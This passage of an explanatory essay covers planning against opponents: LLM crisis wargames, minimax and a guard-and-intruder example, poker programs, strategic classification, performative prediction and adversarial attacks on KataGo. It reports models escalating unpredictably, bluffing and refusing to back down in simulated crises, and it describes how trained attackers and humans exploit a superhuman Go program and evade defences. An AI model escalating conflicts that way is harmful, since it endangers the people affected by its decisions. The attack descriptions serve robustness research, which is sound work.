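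Older simulations had similar problems. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises one in which five models played eight countries over 14 simulated days. All five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. Payne also describes a 2024 comparison in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis and failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents. Developers have since replaced those models, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. It is still unclear why models escalate (League and Dawson, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, 2026).

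In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared models with people. Teams of business students at American universities played countries and organisations in four crises, choosing one economic, one security and one political action in each round. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, then faced the same choices with the same briefings. The models picked the students' option in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second.

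Each choice had between three and six options, so picking at random would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time. The models therefore did little or no better than chance in the second round, when the students were reacting to the results of the first. Agreement fell partly because the first round included a wildfire exercise, which had the highest agreement and no second round. Judging by the number of decisions, there was also only about one student team for each part, and a second team might have disagreed with the first almost as often as the models did.

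In Solopova and colleagues' exercises, the models mostly justified their choices by appealing to cooperation and stability, and reasoned little about an adversary. The models in Payne's study, which included GPT-5.2, bluffed and refused to back down. The two studies measured different things, but the contrast is another reason to doubt that a model responds to crises in one stable way.

None of these experiments checked a model against a real opponent's behaviour. Wolfe used expert opinion, Payne's models faced only one another, and Solopova and colleagues used American students, some of whom played Russia and China. A researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory told SIGNAL Media that it is hard to know how well language models replicate players from one's own side, and much harder to know how well they replicate an adversary.

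### Scarce data and simulation at scale

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) argue that greater military use of AI will make people more important in war. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgement that prediction needs. Businesses often have both, but armies at war may have neither, so the two expect uncertainty and constant controversy. In a passage that OODA Loop quotes, they write that organisations will be able to make more predictions but will not necessarily perform better.

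Data are scarce partly because wars are rare, as CSIS also notes, and partly because each war shows the response to only one set of plans. Goldfarb and Lindsay use "judgement" to mean deciding what to do in light of one's goals and values. The guard's figures of 3 for North and 1 for South are such judgements. The site's owner might disagree with them, and better data on the intruder would not settle the disagreement. If the owner thinks a break-in at North is only 1.5 times as bad as one at South, the guard should move to South whenever *h* is above 1/3, instead of 2/3.

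Supporters of simulation say it can make up for scarce records. Wolfe points out that human experts who play the enemy are expensive, hard to find in large numbers and limited by their own biases, while a model can play at any time. Payne's tournament produced about 780,000 words of strategic reasoning, roughly three times the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis. But an article in War on the Rocks argues that language models playing wargames produce data about language models, and it rejects the hope that they will let planners explore strategic options cheaply and at scale.

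This objection is right about frequencies. If the guard simulates 10,000 intruders and 90% go to North when the guard is at South, the guard knows the simulated rate to within about 0.6 percentage points, but the real intruder's probability of going to North could still be 20%. The objection goes too far if it rules out using models to search for ideas. A simulated intruder who suggests the wall is as useful as a human one who does, and the guard can collect a thousand simulated suggestions and check the best of them.

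Payne considers simulation powerful only if researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning. Manning and Horton were able to do this because they could pay 4,500 people to play the games, but nobody can run a random sample of wars. An analyst could instead test a simulated opponent on past crises, though the model's training data probably included accounts of them. Manning and Horton say that a formal guarantee based on existing data would require data never used to build the model, which they consider impossible to get in practice.

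Crises that happen after a model is trained would be a fairer test, but they too show only how opponents responded to the plans that governments actually followed.

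## Choosing a plan without predicting the opponent

The guard's forecast of what the intruder will do may be unreliable, whether it comes from records, expert judgement, tests or simulations. But in a zero-sum game, a player can limit the average loss without a forecast, using only the payoffs.

### Three nights in four

Suppose the guard draws lots every evening and covers North with probability *g*. An intruder who tries North gets in whenever the guard is at South, which costs the guard 3(1 − *g*) a night on average. An intruder who tries South costs the guard *g*. Raising *g* lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the worse of the two is smallest when they are equal:

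3(1 − *g*) = *g*, which gives *g* = 3/4.

The guard then loses 0.75 a night on average at either gate, and therefore against any habit, mixture or sequence of the two.

| Guard's plan | Loss if intruder always tries North | Loss if intruder always tries South | Worst case | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always North | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Always South | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Fair coin | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
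| North three nights in four | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

*Exploitability* is how much more a plan loses than the minimax plan when the opponent answers it as well as possible.

The intruder can do the same calculation. If he tries North one night in four, the guard loses 0.75 on average at either gate. The guard can therefore keep the loss down to 0.75 and the intruder can keep it up to 0.75, so neither can force anything better. By John von Neumann's *minimax theorem*, which the poker paper *Heads up limit poker is solved* (2017) dates to 1928, every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options has such a number. If *L*(*x*, *y*) is the guard's average loss when the guard uses odds *x* and the intruder uses odds *y*, then

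min over *x* of max over *y* of *L*(*x*, *y*) = max over *y* of min over *x* of *L*(*x*, *y*).

On the left side of the equation, the guard sets the odds first and the intruder responds to them, while on the right side the order is reversed. Because the two sides are equal, a guard who uses the best odds loses nothing by revealing them to the intruder.

A plan chosen for its guarantee can do much worse than necessary against a weak opponent. If the intruder comes by boat and can use only South, the guard loses 0.75 a night for as long as the plan lasts, while a guard at South would lose nothing.

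After the 200 nights at North, drawing lots is still better than staying there, which loses 1 a night. Drawing lots loses 0.75 a night whether the intruder follows a fixed habit or reacts to what he saw the night before. Moving permanently to South loses 3(1 − *h*) a night, where *h* is the probability of a fixed habit, so it beats drawing lots only if *h* is above 3/4. A guard who can't decide whether *h* is 0.5 or 0.7 doesn't need to, because drawing lots is better than moving to South at either value.

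This holds only if the intruder has to choose before he can see where the guard is that night. If he can look first, he always finds the open gate. The guard then loses 1 on three nights and 3 on the fourth, an average of 1.5, and would do better to stay at North and lose 1 every night. The guard has to know whether the intruder can look first, because the minimax plan is different in each case.

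### Reaching the plan by self-play

The game with two gates can be solved with one line of algebra, but larger games need a computer. In 1951 George Brown described a method, now called *fictitious play*, in which a program can play both sides. In each round, the program picks each side's best response to how often the other side has chosen each option so far.

Suppose both sides start at North and settle ties in favour of North. The simulated guard spends 62.5% of the first 8 rounds at North. The cumulative share rises to 90% by round 29, falls to 68% by round 38, rises to 86% by round 85 and falls to 71% by round 103. Each cycle takes longer than the last, but the swings narrow around 75%. Julia Robinson proved, also in 1951, that the shares approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

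The safe plan is the share of rounds the simulated guard spends at each gate over the long run. In any single round, the simulated guard stands at one gate for a reason the other side could work out, so a real guard who copied the rounds one by one would be easy to beat.

Poker programs mostly use a related method called *counterfactual regret minimisation*. For each situation the player can distinguish, the program keeps a running total for each action of how much better it would have done by taking that action. It then chooses actions with probability proportional to their positive totals. This keeps ordinary regret low, which is enough in zero-sum self-play, although that measure was misleading against tit-for-tat because it holds the opponent's past moves fixed.

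To see why, suppose that each side's average regret at the two gates is at most *e*, and let *L* be the simulated guard's average loss. Because the intruder's regret is at most *e*, no single gate would have gained him more than *L* + *e* on average against the guard's average odds. Because the guard's regret is also at most *e*, *L* is at most *e* more than the best single gate would have lost against the intruder's average odds. That loss is at most 0.75, so the guard's average odds lose at most 0.75 + 2*e* against any intruder. As regret shrinks toward zero, those odds become as safe as the minimax plan, even though the simulation involved no real intruder.

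In a very large game a program may stop well short of this, as people have found with self-trained Go programs.

### Poker

In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, two players bet in fixed amounts on partly hidden cards. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) puts the game's size at about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. Researchers at the time could solve only smaller versions, which they made by treating similar hands as the same.

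Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced in 2015 that they had essentially solved the full game of heads-up limit hold'em poker, meaning that a human lifetime of play would be too short to show that the solution was not exact. According to *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved*, a set of class slides from Swarthmore College, the computation divided the game into 110,565 parts spread over 199 machines, and the resulting plan loses less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per game to a perfect opponent.

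No-limit hold'em is far larger because players can bet any amount they have. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, was the first to beat top humans at the two-player version. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) explains a central part of how Libratus works. The program starts with a rough plan for the whole game and, as play goes on, works out a finer one for the rest of the hand.

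The program can't treat the rest of the hand as a separate game. How often a player should call a big bet, for example, depends on which hands the opponent would have bet small with, even though the opponent didn't make that small bet. The program therefore has to keep its new plan consistent with its plan for the whole game. Opponents could also bet amounts that were missing from the simplified game. Earlier programs translated such a bet into one they had planned for, but Brown and Sandholm got much better results by solving the rest of the hand again with the actual bet included.

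Neither program needed records of how people play. The rules of poker specify every legal move, the chips determine the payoffs, and in a two-player game one player wins what the other loses. A program can therefore play both sides correctly, and a real opponent gains most from the outcome that is worst for the program. Few conflicts outside games meet all these conditions.

### Between the safe plan and the best response

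A near-equilibrium program wins slowly against a weak player. Johanson and colleagues tested their program against A60, a failed experimental program that was easy to beat, and measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750.

They also computed a best response to A60 from records of its play, and a *restricted Nash response*. For the restricted Nash response, they assumed the opponent follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays as well as possible against the response. Setting *p* to 0 gives an equilibrium, and setting it to 1 gives a best response. Someone who expected a new version of a program to play 75% of hands like the old one would set *p* to 0.75.

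| Plan | Against A60 | Average against seven other programs | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | +2,170 | −472 | −701 |
| Restricted response to A60 | +582 | +7 | −45 |
| Near-equilibrium | +93 | +51 | 0 |

The best response won heavily against A60 and lost to every other program. The restricted response, with *p* chosen to keep its exploitability near 100, still won six times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium plan did. It roughly broke even against the other seven programs, averaging less than the near-equilibrium plan because it had been prepared for A60.

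Even small errors in the model make a best response less effective. Two of the programs in the test used the same method and differed only in how long it had run. A best response to one won 75 against the other, while the best response to that other program won 106. The restricted responses won 105 and 111.

Johanson and colleagues proved that a restricted response does at least as well against the model as any plan that is no more exploitable. When they lowered *p* from 1 in poker, exploitability dropped steeply while winnings against the model dropped only a little.

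The two gates offer no such bargain. Suppose the guard's model is an intruder who always uses South. An intruder who plays freely will choose North as long as the guard covers it less than 75% of the time, so the guard's average loss is

*pg* + 3(1 − *p*)(1 − *g*).

If *p* is below 3/4, this falls as *g* rises, and the guard should keep the minimax odds. If *p* is above 3/4, this rises with *g*, and the guard should move to South altogether. Intermediate mixtures do as well only when *p* is exactly 3/4. Each 0.1 that the guard saves against the intruder with the boat adds 0.3 to the worst case. The threshold is the same as for *h* because *p* and *h* are the same quantity here.

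The tradeoff is equally strict in matching pennies. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) compares how much a player misses if a belief about the opponent is right with how much the player risks if it is wrong. A player who misses at most 1 − λ must risk at least 1 + λ, so the two add up to at least 2. Poker probably allows a better tradeoff because it contains many separate decisions. A player can exploit the opponent where a mistake would lose little and play safe elsewhere, while the guard has only one decision.

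### Checking the plan, or spending only the surplus

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, limit the risk by checking each plan before using it. Their program looks for habits in the opponent's play that differ from equilibrium by more than chance would explain, and computes restricted responses to them for several values of *p*. It then calculates the most that any opponent could win against each plan, and discards the plan if that amount is over a set budget. A wrong model of the opponent can still reduce the program's winnings, but it can't push the expected loss over the budget, even against an opponent who knows the plan.

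In Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game, a restricted response with *p* at 0.5 kept 46% of the best response's gain against one opponent with only 6% of its exploitability. With the same opponent model and the same *p*, tossing a coin before each hand to choose between an equilibrium and a best response had an exploitability of 2.04, compared with 0.15 for Li and Huang's plan. On hands where the coin toss selects the best response, the opponent can exploit all its flaws.

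The method needs an exact worst case, so it works only in games small enough to search completely. It also needs evidence of the opponent's weaknesses, and Li and Huang found that in short matches of a slightly larger game, the program often couldn't confirm a weakness in time to use it.

*Safe exploitation* sets a stricter limit, requiring the player to guarantee at least the value of the game on average while exploiting mistakes. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) proposes one rule for this, which is to risk only what the opponent's mistakes have already given away.

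Suppose the site has a barred window as well as the two gates, and one night the intruder tries the window and fails to get in. The guard expected to lose 0.75 and lost nothing, which leaves a surplus of 0.75. On the next night the guard can cover North as little as half the time, because the worst-case loss is then 1.5, which exceeds the guarantee by the 0.75 surplus. If the intruder goes to South, the guard's average loss is 0.5 and the surplus grows to 1. If he goes to North, the surplus falls to zero and the guard returns to the minimax odds.

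Without the window, the guard could never start. Both gates have an expected loss of 0.75 against the minimax odds, so an intruder loses nothing by always using South.

The rule measures the surplus against an exact equilibrium, which players can't compute for games as large as no-limit hold'em, as *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) points out. Jeary and Turrini adapt the rule to approximate equilibria. In the version they prove safe, the guarantee is lower by the exploitability of the approximate plan.

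### When the records are thin

Off-path behaviour is also a problem for restricted responses. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) built models of Orange, an over-aggressive poker program. When the models used fewer than 100,000 recorded games, raising *p* made the response both easier to exploit and less profitable against Orange itself.

A million games of Orange playing against itself did not produce a useful model either. Many situations never came up in those games, and the researchers had filled the gaps by assuming that Orange would always call. They got a useful model by recording Orange's games against Probe, a trivial program that never folds and calls or raises at random. Probe plays badly, but it leads its opponent into situations that a sensible player would avoid.

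Their remedy was to set a separate *p* for each situation according to the number of times, *n*, that they had seen the opponent act in it. One version uses

*p* = *n*/(*s* + *n*),

where *s* is a constant. If *s* is 1, *p* is 0 with no observations, 0.5 with one and about 0.91 with ten. In situations with no observations, the program prepares for the worst. When trust grew with the number of observations in this way, even small samples and records of self-play produced useful responses.

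An intruder can see where a guard is before choosing where to go. The guard has 200 observations of what the intruder does when the guard is at North, but none of what he does when the guard is at South. The same rule would have the guard trust those observations and assume that the intruder would go to North if the guard moved to South, so the guard should stay at North.

Even unlimited data can mislead a program that considers too few possibilities. A common method draws a small sample of plans that the opponent might be using and weighs them by the evidence. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, gives an example from rock-paper-scissors. The opponent plays each move a third of the time, and the program is considering three plans:

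| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan 1** | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| **Plan 2** | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| **Plan 3** | 20% | 30% | 50% |

An equal mixture of the three plans would be exactly right. But Plan 1 fits the results slightly better than the other two, so the program becomes more and more certain of Plan 1, even though that plan is wrong.

Ganzfried's method searches all possible plans instead of a sample. He tested it in Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, against 100 random opponents for 3,000 hands each. It ended up winning $0.573 a hand, close to the $0.576 a player could win by knowing the opponent's plan. The sampling methods won between $0.537 and $0.557, and the most profitable equilibrium won $0.173.

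These opponents never changed their plans. Ganzfried also proves that his estimates approach the truth if the player keeps using plans that together reveal the opponent's behaviour, but he warns that a player who always chooses a best response to the current model may not use such plans.

### Robust choice

A planner who can't settle on one probability can still rule some out. *Robust optimisation* means choosing the plan whose worst result across the remaining possibilities is least bad. Brown and Cox recommended this kind of hedging for terrorism risk.

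Suppose the guard is sure only that *h* is between 0.6 and 0.9. Moving to South could then lose from 0.3 to 1.2 a night, while drawing lots at the minimax odds loses 0.75, so the guard should draw lots. If the range were 0.8 to 0.9, moving would lose at most 0.6 and would be the better choice. The guard only has to decide whether the lowest possible value of *h* is above 3/4.

Johanson and Bowling show that the robust plan is a best response if the planner considers only one prior belief about the opponent, and an equilibrium if the planner allows every prior. Their formula for *p* gives the robust plan for a set between these extremes, made up of priors that carry no more weight than *s* observations would.

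Somebody still has to choose the set of beliefs, and the most pessimistic belief in it determines the plan. Ganzfried and Sun make a similar complaint about restricted responses. They think it is too cautious to prepare for a perfect opponent when the model is probably close to the truth, and would rather test how a plan does when the model is slightly wrong. That is reasonable if the errors are small, but a model that assumes an intruder isn't watching the guard is badly wrong if the intruder is.

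### Committing in the open

A planner can also avoid some of the guessing by moving first and letting the opponent see the plan. In a zero-sum game, revealing a minimax plan neither helps nor hurts the planner. When the players' interests are not completely opposed, moving first can improve the planner's outcome.

Against the intruder who doesn't care which gate he uses, the guard loses 0.75 a night on average if both choose in secret. In that equilibrium, the guard covers North half the time and the intruder tries North one night in four. If the guard instead openly commits to covering North on 51% of nights, the intruder goes to South and the average loss falls to 0.51.

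The guard couldn't get this result with a secret plan. If the intruder went to South every night, the guard would want to move there too, and an intruder who expected that would stop going to South. The open commitment works because the guard gives up the option of moving.

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used this idea since 2007. ARMOR, a program from the University of Southern California, produces random schedules for road checkpoints and dog patrols. It assumes that the police move first and that an attacker may watch them for weeks before choosing a target. More valuable targets get more coverage, but nobody can tell from past patrols where the next one will be. The US Federal Air Marshal Service and the Coast Guard later adopted related programs. A lack of attacks could have several explanations, so it is hard to say how many attacks any of these programs has prevented.

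Armed forces can also influence an enemy by making a capability visible. Mesic and Hamilton (2004), of RAND, analysed attacks on targets such as mobile missile launchers as a two-player game. An enemy who expects to lose any launcher that fires may decide not to fire at all. Mesic and Hamilton count that as a success for the attacker, even if the attacker destroys nothing.

Commitment requires more data than the minimax plan. Calculating the 75% odds requires knowing only the guard's own losses, but the 51% odds also depend on what the intruder wants. The guard may be able to learn that from the intruder's responses, if the intruder isn't faking them. If the guard is wrong and the intruder prefers North, the intruder will go there every night and the guard will lose 1.47.

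### When interests partly coincide

A planner who uses minimax prepares for an opponent who wants the planner to do as badly as possible. That assumption is accurate in a zero-sum game, but in the stag hunt it leads the planner to hunt a hare. If both hunters plan this way, they never catch a stag, even though neither wants the other to do badly.

*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for a single-lane bridge. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1. If both swerve they get 0, and if neither does they get −10. Always swerving guarantees at least −1, but an opponent who knows about it can go straight every time. The game has three equilibria. In two, one driver always swerves and the other never does, and in the third each swerves 90% of the time. If each driver picks the equilibrium in which the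 other always swerves, they crash.

Ganzfried proposes assuming that the opponent is trying to do harm with some probability and otherwise chooses a best response. In Chicken, a driver who puts this probability above 10% should always swerve. The probability has to come from judgement, as *h* and *p* do.

Caution doesn't always lower a player's expected payoff. In another of Ganzfried's examples, a defender protects one of three targets, and the two sides' payoffs don't add up to zero. His figures imply that the defender averages about −0.96 in equilibrium. The most cautious plan guarantees the same −0.96 whatever the attacker does, while the equilibrium plan could lose about 3.06 to an attacker who behaved unexpectedly.

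Self-play can fail when players have shared interests, as in the board game Diplomacy. Its seven players write down their moves in secret, reveal them together, and need one another's help to get far. Researchers at Meta trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play to play a version without negotiation. DORA surpassed humans in a two-player variant, but in the seven-player game its style of play was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games. Copies of DORA had learned to cooperate differently from people, so a move that one side meant as support might make no sense to the other.

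Meta responded by training on human play as well. Its 2022 program Diplodocus also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for straying too far from moves people would make. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, two versions came first and third in the ratings. Cicero, from the same year, also negotiated with people in writing, and scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an online league.

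These programs lacked the poker programs' advantage because they needed records of people. Those records would also go out of date if people changed how they cooperate, perhaps after playing against such programs.

### Payoffs and moves outside the model

The guard's 0.75 depends on the figures of 3 and 1. If the guard actually loses 5 from a break-in at North but keeps the old odds, an intruder who goes there every night causes an average loss of 1.25 a night. With the right figure, the guard would cover North five nights in six and lose at most 0.83 a night on average.

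*Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) describes a "copycat" method for repeated zero-sum games in which both sides have the same options and payoffs. A player who sees only the opponent's moves, and never learns the payoffs, can use it to get an average result that approaches zero, the value of such a game. The guard can't use this method because guarding a gate and breaking in through one involve different options.

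Moves missing from the model are a bigger danger. Libratus could respond to an unplanned bet because the rules of poker define which bets are legal, but a guard has no complete list of the ways into a building. Suppose the intruder can also climb the wall, and the guard loses 2 if he does. A guard who covers only the two gates loses 2 every night the intruder climbs the wall, however the guard divides the nights between the gates. If a colleague playing the intruder finds the wall first, the guard can cover North on 60% of nights and the wall on 40%, leave South open, and lose at most 1.2 a night on average.

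## How trained models perform against opponents who adapt

A trained model can lose repeatedly to an opponent who uses a strategy its training did not cover, and the usual way of testing models may not reveal this weakness. Developers normally score a model on a test set, a collection of cases kept out of its training. The score estimates how the model will do on new cases from the same source. If people or programs choose the new cases in response to the model, the score only measures performance against the opponents in the test.

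### Errors that an opponent looks for

Suppose spam comes in 1,000 kinds, all equally common, and a filter misses 10 of them. A test on 10,000 random spam messages will put the miss rate at about 1%, accurate to about 0.2 percentage points. But a spammer who tries one kind after another in random order will need an average of only 91 attempts to find one that gets through. He can then send only that kind, and the filter will miss all of his spam.

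If the developers fix half of the gaps, the error rate on a random test falls to 0.5% and the spammer's search takes about 167 attempts. If they fix all but one, the error rate falls to 0.1% and the search takes about 500. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% makes the search only about five and a half times as long, and once the spammer finds a gap, the filter still misses everything he sends. The longer search helps only if failed attempts have a downside for him or if the developers notice them.

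Researchers use "adaptive" for two different abilities. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents from malicious instructions, distinguishes attackers who know how a defence works from those who refine their attempts by trying them on the target. The spammer needs only to be able to refine his attempts, but knowing how a defence works would also let him anticipate it.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that scoring game-playing programs against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs, which exploit particular flaws in those opponents but have serious flaws of their own. In small games, researchers can calculate a program's exploitability exactly. In large ones, they can train a new program to beat it. If the new program wins, that proves the original has a weakness, but if it loses, a better attacker might still succeed.

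*VGC-Bench* (2025) shows that a program's results can be very different against opponents trained to beat it. Its best program for competitive Pokémon, a game of battles between teams of creatures, won all 5 matches against an intermediate human player and 2 of 5 against an advanced one. It also won matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships. The researchers then trained opponents to beat the strongest program in each of four settings, and after 3 million training steps every one of these opponents won about 100% of its games. Strong human players could also learn to beat the best program after enough games in a row.

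A program that has stopped learning is easier to attack because the way it responds no longer changes. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes attackers trained against frozen versions of Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Because these versions were fixed, a small neural network was enough for each attacker. The attackers' winnings fell to about 0.25 units a round against more advanced versions of Solly, so further self-play had removed some of its weaknesses.

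*AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that practised against deliberately flawed players, among others, and learned to exploit their mistakes. Its developers made the standard assumption that flawed players don't adapt, so good results against them would not show how the program would do against someone only pretending to play badly.

### Models that change their own data

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models classification as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first by choosing a classifier, a rule for sorting cases into categories. Contestant can then change his details to get a better result, but each change has a cost. Jury wants to classify him correctly according to his original details, and assumes that he will choose his best response.

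Suppose a lender wants to lend to people whose honest credit score is above 60. A loan is worth 10 to an applicant, and each extra point on the score costs 1 to fake. If the cutoff is 60, everyone between 50 and 60 will fake enough points to reach it. If the lender raises the cutoff to 70, only people above 60 will find it worthwhile to reach it, so the lender approves the right people. But people with honest scores between 60 and 70 now have to fake points to get a loan they already deserved.

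The lender also has to know how much it costs to fake each point. If each point costs only 0.5, a cutoff of 70 lets in everyone above 50. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to calculate a nearly optimal classifier when the costs have a certain simple form. For general costs, even finding an approximately optimal classifier is NP-hard, so no fast method is known and probably none exists.

In a simulation in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), a classifier was right 81% of the time when nobody changed their details. When people could change them, its accuracy fell to about 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Training a classifier to anticipate the changes restored accuracy to about 80%. However, that classifier relied on the correct costs of making those changes, which a real lender might not know, and the simulated people always chose their best response.

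*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies any model whose predictions affect the data it later has to predict. Strategic classification is a special case. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), the main difference between the two is that performative prediction assumes the data change smoothly with the model and doesn't require a model of what the people behind the data want.

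Let θ be the model's settings and D(θ) the distribution of the data once the model is in use. Let ℓ(*z*; θ) be the *loss*, or penalty for error, on a case *z*. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], where *Z* comes from D(θ).

Developers often deal with changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect new data, fit the model that does best on those data, and repeat. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its deployment produces, so that retraining does not change it. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk.

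Repeated retraining settles on a stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most the distribution can move per unit of change in the model. The loss's strong convexity, γ, is its minimum upward curvature around its lowest point. The loss's smoothness, β, is the most its slope can change when the data or the model's settings change by one unit. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is less than 1.

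In the traffic example, 900 − 0.8*x* drivers take the ring road after a forecast of *x* cars, so the sensitivity is 0.8. If the station starts with a forecast of 700 and then always forecasts the previous day's count, the counts are 340, 628, 398 and 582, and they approach 500. If drivers reacted more strongly, so that 1,100 − 1.2*x* of them took the ring road, a forecast of 500 would still come true. But starting from 700, the counts would be 260, 788, 154 and 915, swinging further each day until nearly everyone was on the same road.

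A model that retraining no longer changes may still perform poorly. Suppose a newsletter forecasts the price of a share, and a higher forecast attracts more speculators. The price averages $10 whatever the forecast, but it is equally likely to land above or below $10 by 0.9 times the forecast. Forecasting the average minimizes the expected squared error for a given set of possible prices, so the first retraining sets the forecast to $10 and later ones leave it there. The price is then either $1 or $19, and the squared error is 81 in both cases. A forecast of $5.50 would attract fewer speculators, so the price would be either $5.05 or $14.95, and the average squared error would be about 45.

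The sensitivity in this example is 0.9, so it meets the condition for retraining to settle. If the sensitivity were 0.1, the settled forecast would have an error of 1.00 and the best one 0.99. This fits what Perdomo and colleagues found: under their conditions, a stable model is approximately optimal, though the gap can be large when the data react strongly. The example adapts one from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), which also describes a case where retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, adds that the model retraining settles on can depend on where it started.

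The two-gate example has both kinds of solution. Against the intruder who doesn't care which gate he uses, the equilibrium odds are stable and the guard loses 0.75 a night, while openly covering North on 51% of nights reduces the loss to 0.51. Retraining would find neither solution, because the intruder switches gates when the guard's odds of covering North pass 50%, so a guard who always responds to last month's log will keep switching too.

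### Decline after a model goes into use

A fraud detector can become less accurate even if no fraudster reacts to it, for example when customers start using a new payment method or holiday shopping makes normal purchases look unusual. Statisticians call such changes *drift*. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) is about telling this ordinary drift apart from changes that the model itself causes. The two need different remedies, because retraining on more recent data can correct for a new payment method, but fraudsters may react to the retrained detector as well.

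A bank could separate adaptation from drift by running a second fraud detector that records its verdicts but never blocks a payment. Comparing accuracy before and after launch can't separate them. Suppose both detectors catch 90% of fraud in January, and by June the active one catches 70% and the silent one 82%. Fraudsters get no feedback from the silent detector, so its 8-point fall is probably mostly drift, and the other 12 points of the active detector's 20-point fall are probably adaptation. The comparison would understate adaptation if the detectors relied on similar signs, because a trick that evaded one would often evade the other.

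The simulated fall from 81% to 54% doesn't show how quickly a real detector would decline, because the simulated people reacted at once and the researchers chose how hard it was for them to do so. Real opponents have to notice the model, find a weakness and decide that using it is worth the trouble, which can take years. Many Go players practised and analysed games with the program KataGo after its release in 2019. Yet when Wang, Gleave and colleagues found serious weaknesses in it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022), they knew of nobody who had exploited them.

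### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. It learned by playing against itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. More search generally makes it stronger.

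Wang and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat KataGo. Each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers could run that network on any position but could not inspect its weights. They started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as they began to win.

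A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker exploited this by leading KataGo to pass when KataGo was behind under the scoring rules it had trained on. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took about 20 GPU days (a GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

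They trained a new attacker against the patched version, using about 2,220 GPU days, or 14% of KataGo's training. This one led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. The first two rows below are for the patched version and the last two for the original:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
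| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions a move. Examining 10 million takes over an hour a move, even on expensive home hardware. In games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the opponent captured its stones.

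The attacker that beat KataGo was a bad Go player that lost to human amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, who would beat those amateurs, so the attacker won by finding a particular fault in KataGo rather than by playing better. The attacker would have ranked far below KataGo in an ordinary league table.

People could exploit the fault too. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. Other players have since used the same method against several other leading programs.

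### Testing the defences with new attackers

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of its 50 games against a new version that examined just 32 positions a move. However, after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU days, it won 47% of 400 games against the new version with 4,096 positions a move. It still used rings, in a slightly different way. Anyone who had tested KataGo only against the known attack would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

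In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, training attackers after each defence was in place. The first was KataGo's own method of practising from known ring positions. In the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it for nine rounds. In the third, they replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the fault came from the way the usual network reads the board one small area at a time.

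| Defence | New attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions (December 2023) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions (December 2023) | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| More known positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
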